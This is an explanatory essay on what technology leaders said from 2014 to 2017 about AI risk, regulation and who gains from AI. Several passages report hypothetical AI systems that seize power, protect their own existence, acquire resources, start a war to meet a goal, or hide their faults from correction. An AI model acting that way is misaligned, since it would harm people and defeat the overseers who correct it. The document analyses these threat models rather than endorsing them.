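# What technology leaders have said about the risks of AI and about who will share its benefits

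## Who made these statements, and the ideas they rely on

Since 2014, some of the best-known people in the technology industry have said publicly what they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do to the world. Some have said it could end civilisation, and others have called such talk irresponsible. Some expect it to make everyone rich, while others think it will mainly enrich its owners. Many of these speakers build or finance AI, so they know things that outsiders do not, but they also stand to gain or lose money from what the public believes. As a result, people have argued about the speakers' motives almost as much as about their predictions.

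Here, "technology leader" means any founder, chief executive or major investor of a technology company who speaks publicly about AI. This excludes executives in other industries, such as the banker Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, who warned at the 2026 World Economic Forum that a rapid roll-out of AI could bring civil unrest, as Computer Weekly reported. The leaders included differ widely in how directly they work on AI. Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Elon Musk at xAI lead companies that build the most capable models, and they see test results before outsiders do. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are less directly involved. In 2012 Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price. Nerlich (2023) recalls in *Artificial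 intelligence and existential risk* that some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

Stephen Hawking, the theoretical physicist who died in 2018, did not run a company or do AI research. He is included here because the public heard the scientists and the businesspeople together. In May 2014 he wrote an article on AI for *The Independent* with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the only one of the four who had spent a career in the field. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, mentioned comments by both Musk and Hawking when explaining the sudden press interest. Nerlich, who read about 200 British newspaper articles on AI and existential risk,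 noticed that Musk's name appeared more often from 2015, alongside those of Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Dates

- January 2014: Google confirms that it is buying DeepMind, a British AI start-up. Press reports put the price at $400 million to $500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014).
- July 2014: Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
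- December 2015: Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others announce OpenAI, a $1 billion non-profit research project.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.
- September 2026: Anthropic reports that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, a figure that comes from Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.
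- 20 November 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, found with Claude. Independent mathematicians confirm it by computer the next day, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports.
- December 2026: AI has solved several famous open problems, and it does part of the research at the companies that build it.

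### Superintelligence, existential risk and present harms

Bostrom's book gave the debate its central term, superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. According to Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026), some people wondered after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether superintelligence had begun. Under Bostrom's definition, a proof even of a very hard theorem cannot settle that question, because mathematics is only one domain.

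Bostrom argued that people would struggle to control a superintelligence, and that it might seize worldwide power to achieve its goals, whatever they were. Part of his worry was that machines might advance quickly from human level to far beyond it, because once machines much cleverer than people start designing other machines, each generation can build a better one. He used the term "intelligence explosion" for this process.

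In 2014 this was theory, but some of it can now be roughly measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point, though its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. More code does not necessarily mean more progress, so better evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on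 how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other laboratories. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. All of these figures point towards acceleration, but outsiders cannot say with any confidence how large it is.

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would end intelligent life from Earth "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction qualifies, and so does a global dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, an example similar to one in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*. A world war with conventional weapons does not, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom classed such a war as "endurable", but insisted that the label did not make it acceptable. By the same reasoning, mass unemployment caused by AI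 would be a disaster but not an existential one, unless it somehow became permanent and closed off humanity's future. Public speakers often use the term more loosely, so a given speaker may not mean it in Bostrom's sense.

The usual argument that an AI system could harm people starts from how hard it is to write down what one wants. It does not depend on malice or on a machine "waking up", a picture Muehlhauser called a misconception. Suppose a company instructs an AI system to reduce the number of customer complaints. The system could do that by improving service or by hiding the complaints form. A person would know that the company meant better service, but the instruction does not rule out hiding the form. Russell, whom Muehlhauser cites, described two problems. First, the goals that people give a machine may not match human values, which are themselves very hard to pin down. Second, a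 sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources whatever its goal, because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. Together, these problems can lead to people being harmed as a side effect.

Muehlhauser did not think that this established a serious threat, because the technical problem might look easier after a few more decades of research, or governments might cooperate as they did over chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The argument also did not depend on powerful AI being close. Muehlhauser favoured early work because the research and coordination might take several decades. AI scientists at the time were also less alarmed than the headlines suggested. In a survey of the most-cited among them, which Muehlhauser summarised, respondents on average gave an 8% probability to existential catastrophe from human-level AI and 40% to an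 outcome that was "on balance good". Muehlhauser warned against relying too heavily on those numbers, since people who build AI systems are not experts at long-range forecasting.

Researchers call an AI system "misaligned" when it has "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly", according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by ASIS International. Those groups may want different things, and a system that did exactly what its owner asked could still work against everyone else. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what someone intends would therefore leave open whose goals it should serve.

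Present harms are the damage that AI already does or is close to doing, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and job loss. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, list scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images among the criminal uses of AI. They say that such harms are well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but Bengio and colleagues left these out in 2026 to focus on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. Present and future dangers also overlap, since criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and a more capable system could make the same kind of attack far worse.

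### Who receives the income

People get income mainly from labour, which means wages, or from capital, which means profits, interest, dividends and rent from things they own. Most working-age households live on wages. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated. In the United States, the richest tenth of households hold the great majority of company shares.

A made-up example shows how automation can shift income from workers to owners. Each year, a firm has $10 million left after paying its suppliers. It pays $6 million in wages, and the owners receive the other $4 million. The firm then buys an AI service for $1 million a year that does the work of staff who earned a total of $3 million. If sales hold steady, wages fall to $3 million and the owners receive $6 million. The firm's workers lose $3 million a year. Of that, $2 million goes to the owners and $1 million to the AI supplier,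 which will pay some of it to its own staff.

If rival firms buy the same service, they will probably cut their prices to win customers, and then the owners' extra $2 million passes to the public as cheaper goods. The dismissed staff may find other jobs, perhaps better ones if the economy has grown. But a supplier without serious competition could charge $2.9 million for its service instead of $1 million and keep nearly all of the saving. And if AI can also do the jobs the dismissed staff would have moved to, their wages will not recover. Much of the disagreement among technology leaders over who will benefit stems from different expectations about how competitive the market for AI will be and how much work will remain that only people can do.

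Economists do not yet know how widely AI's benefits will be shared. In January 2024, the International Monetary Fund said AI would "likely worsen overall inequality" if policymakers did nothing to prevent it, according to Computer Weekly. Two years later, AI's effect on the world's labour market was still uncertain, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*.

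Speakers also often use "inequality" without distinguishing between two meanings. Inequality within a country is the gap between its richer and poorer residents, whereas inequality between countries is the gap between their average incomes. The two can move in opposite directions, as they did from about 1990, when fast growth in China and India narrowed the gap between countries while incomes within both grew more unequal. AI could plausibly widen both gaps, since the companies that own the leading models are in a handful of places and the use of AI is spreading unevenly. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that more than 50% of the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A policy that shared AI's profits among all Americans would not help a translator in Nairobi who lost work to a Californian company's model,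 because that translator has no claim on American tax revenue.

Technology leaders who want governments to share the gains from AI have mostly turned to a few ideas that are older than the current debate. One is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person regardless of need or work. Unlike most welfare benefits, it does not shrink as the recipient earns more, which makes it simple but expensive. At $1,000 a month for each of roughly 260 million American adults, it would cost about $3.1 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits.

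A robot tax is a tax on automated labour, meant to replace the taxes that governments once collected on human wages. American employers and employees together pay 15.3% of most wages in payroll tax, so a job at $50,000 a year brings in $7,650 before income tax. If software takes over the job, the government loses that money unless it collects enough tax on the extra profit. Deciding what to tax is difficult. A warehouse robot clearly does work that people used to do, but so do spreadsheets, which took over work from clerks and which hardly anyone wants to tax.

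A public wealth fund is an investment fund that the public owns, and its returns go to citizens as payments or to public spending. Alaska's fund, which grew out of oil revenue, pays residents a yearly dividend, and Norway's helps finance the national budget. In the example of the made-up firm, a fund that held shares in the firm or its AI supplier would collect part of the money that used to be wages, and its income would rise with profits. But the fund would first have to acquire the shares, and somebody would have to pay for them or give them up.

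### What a statement can prove about its speaker

Technology leaders have given their views in forms ranging from offhand answers on a stage to long policy documents, and some of these are better evidence than others of what a person has thought through. Spoken remarks are the weakest evidence, because the speaker is answering someone else's question, often without time to add conditions, and reporters will print the most vivid phrase. A tweet is at least something the speaker chose to write, but it leaves little room for probabilities or reasons. Repetition can make either look weightier than it was, even though it adds no new evidence of what the speaker thinks. For example, Nerlich's collection includes a December 2015 *Financial Times* article that quotes a 2014 tweet in which Musk compared AI with nuclear weapons.

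How much a signature shows about someone's views depends on how much the letter required them to agree to. The extinction statement of May 2023 is a single sentence, which hundreds of executives and academics could accept while disagreeing about how likely extinction was and what anyone should do about it. An open letter from March 2023 asked for a six-month halt to the training of certain AI systems, so a signature on it shows more. Joint articles are also limited evidence of one person's views. Outsiders can't tell which of the four authors wrote a given line of the 2014 article in *The Independent*, so crediting Hawking with all of it would be a guess.

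Essays are probably the best evidence of a considered view, because an author writing at length has to give reasons and address some objections. Readers can also check later whether the predictions came true. Amodei, for instance, has published long essays on both the benefits and the dangers of AI. However, chief executives write such essays knowing that investors, recruits and regulators will read them.

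Lying to Congress is a crime, so witnesses such as Altman, who testified to the US Senate in May 2023, have a legal reason to be truthful about company facts, such as what a model did in a test. The law has little effect on forecasts, because nobody can prove that a prediction about 2040 was a lie.

Policy papers tend to be the most specific statements, with tax rates, institutions and sometimes dates that a critic can examine. Several staff members usually write them, probably including lawyers and lobbyists. The papers set out what a company would like lawmakers to do, which may be quite different from what its chief executive privately expects.

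## The warnings of 2014 to 2017 that AI could escape human control

Most of the warnings that made AI's dangers a popular subject between 2014 and 2017 were answers to questions. The speakers rarely had time to make a full argument, so readers have to piece it together from remarks at different events over three years.

### What prompted each warning

In May 2014, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned in The Independent against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. Their article was prompted by the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind ends up inside a computer. They wrote that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets, and that AI might next bring both great wealth and great upheaval to the economy. Further ahead, machines might redesign themselves repeatedly until they could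 outwit financial markets and manipulate political leaders. The scientists argued that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

Their request was mild by comparison. They invited readers to ask themselves what they could do, and complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. One of the four was the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had co-founded it, as Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* mentions, but the biographical notes under their article left that out.

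Musk's first comments drew little notice. In June 2014 he told the television channel CNBC that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them. According to Emerj, an AI research and media company that catalogued his statements up to 2017, he answered "I don't know" when the hosts asked what anyone could do about the danger. In early August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

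Musk made a widely repeated remark about AI on 24 October 2014, while taking audience questions at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes his answer, in which he began with "If I were to guess" and said that AI was probably our biggest existential threat. He said he was increasingly inclined to want some national and perhaps international oversight. He then said that "we are summoning the demon", and described the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and feels sure he can control it. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had given his warning "in no uncertain terms", although Musk had introduced it as a guess.

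Hawking gave his best-known warning in December 2014, when the BBC asked about the software he used to speak. Motor neurone disease had paralysed him, and Intel, with help from the keyboard company SwiftKey, had built him a new system that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. He said that such primitive AI had been very useful, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", because it would redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution limited people. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who thought people would stay in charge for "a decently long time" but said nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

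In January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Gates how much of a threat superintelligence would be. Gates wrote that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well". He expected their intelligence to be strong enough to worry about a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

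Hawking held his own Reddit session that year, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted the questions and answers in October. Hawking gave reasons for his views and responded to people who disagreed, unlike in the BBC interview.

Musk's fullest statement of the period came on 15 July 2017, before the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada relayed a question about whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk replied that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation, and that people would not know how to react until they "see robots going down the street killing people". KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) reports that he called AI "the scariest problem" because of the advanced systems he had seen. But in the transcript, The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, he uses the phrase directly after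 predicting that robots will do everything better than people and admitting that he does not know what to do about it, so he may have meant either unemployment or AI as a whole.

### The argument the speakers shared

Together, the statements make an argument that none of the speakers set out in full. Machines may come to surpass people, and a machine that does so will be dangerous if it has the wrong goals, even without malice. The first serious failure may leave no chance to correct it. Governments usually regulate after a disaster, so in this case they have to start before one. Several parts of this argument are older than Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk had recommended, and the part about regulation is Musk's own.

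The four scientists argued that machines can surpass people because no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does. Hawking added on Reddit that humans are cleverer than their ape-like ancestors, and that Einstein was cleverer than his parents, though they did not design him. Both points show that greater intelligence is possible, but neither shows that engineers can build it or how long they would need. Events have since settled the question in some fields, including one of the hardest kinds of mathematics, with the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

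The warnings relied on a stronger claim, that an intelligence explosion was possible. Hawking thought that machines might come to exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Bostrom's book developed the idea of an intelligence explosion at length, but the scientists credited it to the mathematician Irving Good, who published it in 1965. They took the word "singularity" for it from the writer Vernor Vinge.

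Whether the improvements keep compounding or level off depends on whether each one makes the next easier or harder. If every generation of AI designs a successor 50% better than itself, the system after ten generations is about 58 times as good as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 50% to 25% to 12.5% and so on, no system will ever be even 2.4 times as good as the original. Neither Hawking nor Musk explained in these statements why he expected the first pattern. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up AI research, but one uncertain measurement is not enough to distinguish the two patterns.

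The part about goals owes more to Bostrom. In 2003 he described a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible, which therefore turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. At a *Vanity Fair* event in October 2014, Musk gave a version in which an AI told to get rid of spam email decides that the best way is to get rid of humans. For the governors he invented an AI told to raise the value of a share portfolio. It buys shares in arms makers and bets against companies that sell to consumers, then starts a war by hacking an airline's routing system and sending a passenger jet over a conflict zone. Musk stressed that this was hypothetical.

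A teacher of AI wrote to Hawking that the real danger was the ordinary one of complicated code behaving unpredictably, and that the press had turned Hawking's view into a belief in "evil AI". Hawking agreed about the press. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he replied. He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill, even though the teacher has nothing against ants.

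A biologist asked Hawking why AI would want to take over, since living things compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured those that reproduced, and nothing similar has shaped AI. Hawking conceded that a designed machine could have any goals, but he made the same point as Russell about survival and resources, crediting it to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

That answers the biologist only for a system that plans far ahead, can act in the world and pursues its goal without limit. A spam filter in 2014 only sorted messages. Musk's example has also aged badly because current language models can easily tell that someone who wants less spam does not want fewer people. Hawking's example holds up better because his engineer knows that the ants are there and what will happen to them, but does not count it as a reason to stop. A machine could likewise understand what people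 want and give their wishes no weight.

Musk's comparison of AI to a demon fits this part of the argument poorly, because demons are malicious. He was more careful in a CNN Money interview in September 2015. He said that everyone would notice a robot walking around like a person, but they might miss the danger of a bank of servers in a vault with access to every camera and microphone on the network.

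Bostrom also argued in his 2002 paper that nobody can handle existential risks by trial and error, because after the error there may be no one left to learn from it. Musk told the governors much the same when he contrasted AI with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which hurt some people but never threatened society as a whole. At the Boao Forum in China in March 2015, he had compared AI with nuclear energy, which is easy to release and very difficult to contain.

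The warning that AI could escape human control depends largely on how fast AI improves. Emerj noted that Musk expected AI to far exceed human ability almost as soon as it matched it, and that many AI researchers did not. If progress is gradual, weaker systems will go wrong first, in ways that people can survive and study. Progress has mostly followed this pattern so far, with companies releasing models in many steps and correcting faults that users found. But such corrections help with a much more capable system only if it fails in similar ways, and it might not if it is clever enough to hide its faults.

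Musk argued for early regulation. Normally, he told the governors, a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and years later a new agency starts work against the industry's opposition. There is good evidence for that pattern. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But governments sometimes act first. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. It probably helped that such a laser is easy to define, unlike a dangerous AI system.

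Musk's second reason for regulation did not depend on disasters. He reasoned that a company that slows down to check its AI will lose to competitors that don't, and its shareholders will complain. Only a regulator can make every company slow down together. This reasoning applies to medium-sized risks as well as existential ones, so a person can accept it while rejecting the rest of his argument.

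Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent years cutting regulations, objected that if natural gas had first been described as colourless, odourless and explosive, people would have wanted to ban it and nobody would have it today. He asked what rules Musk wanted beyond "slow down". Musk replied with a narrower proposal, that a new agency should first "gain insight" into what AI companies were doing and only then write safety rules. Earlier in the conversation, Musk had himself given an example of what Ducey feared, the old rules that made someone walk a hundred paces ahead of a motor car with a lantern. An agency that starts by watching is less likely to write such rules, but it also gives up some of the head start that Musk said was essential. KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado took the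 warning seriously enough to look into how states could respond. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg publicly criticised the warning.

### Where Gates, Musk and Hawking differed

Gates, Musk and Hawking disagreed about when the danger would come, though the press tended to present them as a single camp. Gates expected decades of benefits first, while Musk thought the danger was a matter of years away. Hawking told Reddit users not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetime.

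They also wanted different things done. Hawking wanted research to begin at once because it might take decades. Musk had no answer in June 2014, but he favoured some oversight that October and a federal agency by 2017. He also told the Boao Forum that AI safety deserved "vastly more effort" than making AI more capable. Gates was unconvinced about regulation, and wrote on Reddit in March 2016 that he had not seen "any concrete proposal" for it (Hutt, 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*).

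In the same answer, Gates said he shared Musk and Hawking's view that it is dangerous for a few people to control a platform with extreme intelligence. This worry differs from the one in most of their warnings because it applies even to an AI that obeys its owners perfectly.

Their agreement is also weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) shows that Musk and Hawking both advised CSER, the Cambridge centre that Tallinn helped to found. Hawking wrote with Tegmark, whose institute Musk later funded, and Gates cited Musk by name.

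### The open letters and the Asilomar principles

The collective texts were much calmer than the interviews. The earliest, the Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed a conference that the institute held in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. The letter recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and stated that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction or superintelligence. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that on 15 January Musk announced $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's aims.

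Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January, and more than 8,000 people signed later. Besides Musk and Hawking, the signatories included the heads of DeepMind, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Jen-Hsun Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, also signed, but later that month he said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. These positions are consistent, so a signature does not show that the signer shared Hawking's fears.

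The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), dated 28 July, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It defined autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition included armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria, but excluded cruise missiles, because humans choose their targets. The letter argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare materials, so every major army could mass-produce them and they would soon reach terrorists and dictators. Stop Killer Robots (2015) reported 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers.

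This letter is about the danger from people whose weapons do what they want, and has little to do with machines escaping control. Yet the title of the Associated Press' *Say No to Skynet* (2015) refers to the fictional AI that turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films.

Two years later, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries, including Musk, wrote to the United Nations. The UN had planned expert talks on autonomous weapons for that August but cancelled the first meeting because some states had not paid their contributions. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders asked governments to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter does not use the word "ban", but the organisers' press release called for one, as Fortune (2017) pointed out, so journalists were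 not to blame for the stronger version.

Toby Walsh, the Australian AI professor who helped to organise the letter, wanted a ban. He said in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that in the short term he worried more about "stupid AI than smart AI", meaning machines that cannot follow the laws of war. Ryan Gariepy, the first founder to sign, saw a practical difficulty because he knew of no feature that an outside inspector could easily check to tell a fully autonomous weapon from a partly autonomous one. He preferred records showing which person had authorised an attack.

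A joint statement finally addressed superintelligence in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute brought about 150 people to Asilomar in California. IIIM (2017), an Icelandic research institute whose director attended, lists Musk, Hassabis and Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, among the participants. The meeting produced 23 cautiously worded principles. Because experts disagreed, the text on LegiScan advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI might one day do. It says planning for catastrophic risks should be in proportion to their expected impact. GeekWire reported that the principles also called for "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves, and for superintelligence to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

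More than 800 people soon endorsed the Asilomar principles, including Musk, Hawking and Hassabis. *Newsweek*'s headline had Musk and Hawking warning of an "AI arms race", but only one of the 23 principles dealt with an arms race, and it concerned weapons. The principles contained no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, so a company could sign them without changing its work. In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the letter that called for a six-month halt, quoted the Asilomar passage on careful planning and said that such planning "is not happening".

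### How the dated forecasts turned out

Musk's most specific forecast became public by accident in November 2014, when a comment under his name appeared on the website Edge, below a piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The comment, which soon disappeared, put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". Readers of the forum LessWrong, in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, wondered whether an impostor had written it, partly because it sounded overconfident. Musk's spokespeople confirmed that it was his, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* said he had meant it to stay private. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK* said killer robots would arrive within five years, but the comment does not mention robots.

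The ten years ran out in November 2024. No digital superintelligence had escaped onto the internet, which was the danger Musk had written about, so his forecast failed on any natural reading. Criminals were using AI for fraud by then, and a determined defender could call that seriously dangerous. Some of his critics erred further in the other direction. Byron Reese, a technology writer, answered in *Entrepreneur* that AI of the kind seen in films was "a century or more away", which looks far too long after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

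Musk's forecast about cars is close to failing too. He told the governors in July 2017 that almost all new cars would drive themselves within ten years. With seven months left, nearly all new cars still need a human driver. The 2015 weapons letter was more accurate in predicting that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone that way.

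Gates made his predictions in the same Reddit session as his warning. Design News (2015) quotes him as expecting computers to be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years, and they were. He also expected robots to have solved tasks such as picking fruit or moving hospital patients by then, but people still did most of that work in 2025. In judging the danger, he had assumed that machines would take over many ordinary jobs first and become worryingly intelligent a few decades later. Instead, AI reached the top level of mathematics before robots could reliably pick strawberries, so the decades Gates expected between the two stages may not come.

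## The reply that the fears are premature and do harm

Zuckerberg criticised Musk on Sunday 23 July 2017, eight days after Musk spoke to the governors, while taking questions on Facebook Live from his garden in Palo Alto. Like most of the warnings, the criticism came in response to a question. A viewer who had watched an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear for the future asked what Zuckerberg thought.

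Zuckerberg said that he was especially optimistic about AI and did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he found "pretty irresponsible". IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quotes his reasons. He said that AI was already helping doctors to diagnose diseases and choose drugs, and that it would bring better care to people who could not get it before. It could also prevent car accidents, which were still a leading cause of death. He accepted that people can use any technology for good or bad and that its builders have to be careful, but he objected to slowing down. He said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis, and that he did not see how people could do that "in good conscience". He expected many of the improvements within five to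 ten years, according to Kennedy (2017), in *AI bunfight erupts*.

On Tuesday Musk tweeted that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg, and called Zuckerberg's understanding of it "limited". Samuelson (2017) reports in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* that when another user suggested winning over sceptics with a well-written, strongly argued blog post, Musk replied that a film was coming soon. He also tweeted that AI hardware and software were improving at a "double exponential" rate, meaning that their doubling time keeps shrinking. That evening Zuckerberg posted about a Facebook research paper that had won a prize at a computer-vision conference. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, Vanian (2017) read the post as a reply to Musk.

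The two men were mostly talking about different things. Musk feared a future system that nobody could control, while Zuckerberg defended the AI of 2017 and its near successors. Zuckerberg also grouped people who warn about AI with people who want to slow it down and people who are "against AI". Musk was not against AI. He had helped to found OpenAI and ran a car company that depended on machine learning. *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), an AFP report, mentions that he was also backing a start-up that would connect brains to computers so that people could keep up with the machines.

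### Ng, Schmidt and the Luddite Award

Others had already argued against the warnings in more detail. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said overcrowding might kill people there in a few hundred years, once the planet was settled, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* also quotes him as conceding that evil AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years.

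Ng did take job losses from AI seriously. In March 2016 he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years, and he suggested a basic income or paying people to study (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He did not mind other people forming committees on killer robots, but he did not want to sit on one. He argued that researchers cannot make a technology safe before they know what it will look like. That is a reasonable worry, and some of the safety research of 2015 did turn out to have little to do with language models. Russell replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that AI companies were already trying to build the technology in question. He compared this to moving the human race to Mars without planning for what people would breathe there.

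Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, spoke at Columbia University that month, shortly after Google's program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. Roberts (2016) reports in *Google’s Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs* that Schmidt said computers running amok belonged in films. He also thought AI had hit a huge computational roadblock. It could solve problems only after people had done the hard work of defining them, and AlphaGo had taken teams of people two years to program.

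In June Schmidt wrote a longer piece, *Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence*, with Sebastian Thrun, who had worked with him on Google's self-driving cars (Schmidt and Thrun, 2016). They recalled that people had once expected the Kodak camera to destroy art and had thought electricity too dangerous to use, and said these fears faded once millions of people had the technology. They also argued that AI learns from mistakes better than people do, because a whole fleet of self-driving cars can learn from one car's error, while a driver rarely learns from another driver's crash. They thought the doomsday scenarios deserved "thoughtful consideration" and mentioned Google's research on how to interrupt an AI system.

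The camera and electricity are convenient examples because both turned out well. Doctors also warned early about asbestos and leaded petrol, and they were right. Electricity became reasonably safe partly because people took the danger seriously and wrote rules for wiring.

Hackett (2017), in *Alphabet's Eric Schmidt*, reports that Schmidt told a security conference in February 2017 that he had been "proven completely wrong" about AI. He meant his early doubts about how useful it would be. He did not retract what he had said about the danger until later. In May 2023 he told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that AI posed an existential risk, by which he meant that very many people could be harmed or killed.

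The harshest reply came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that gives an annual Luddite Award for the worst anti-technology idea. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won a month-long public vote with 27%, ahead of nine other nominees, including the campaign to ban killer robots. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, and that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk. But he thought doomsday scenarios would frighten policymakers and the public into supporting less research and adopting AI more slowly. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the award "dumb" and noted that the previous one had gone to the American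 states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to buyers.

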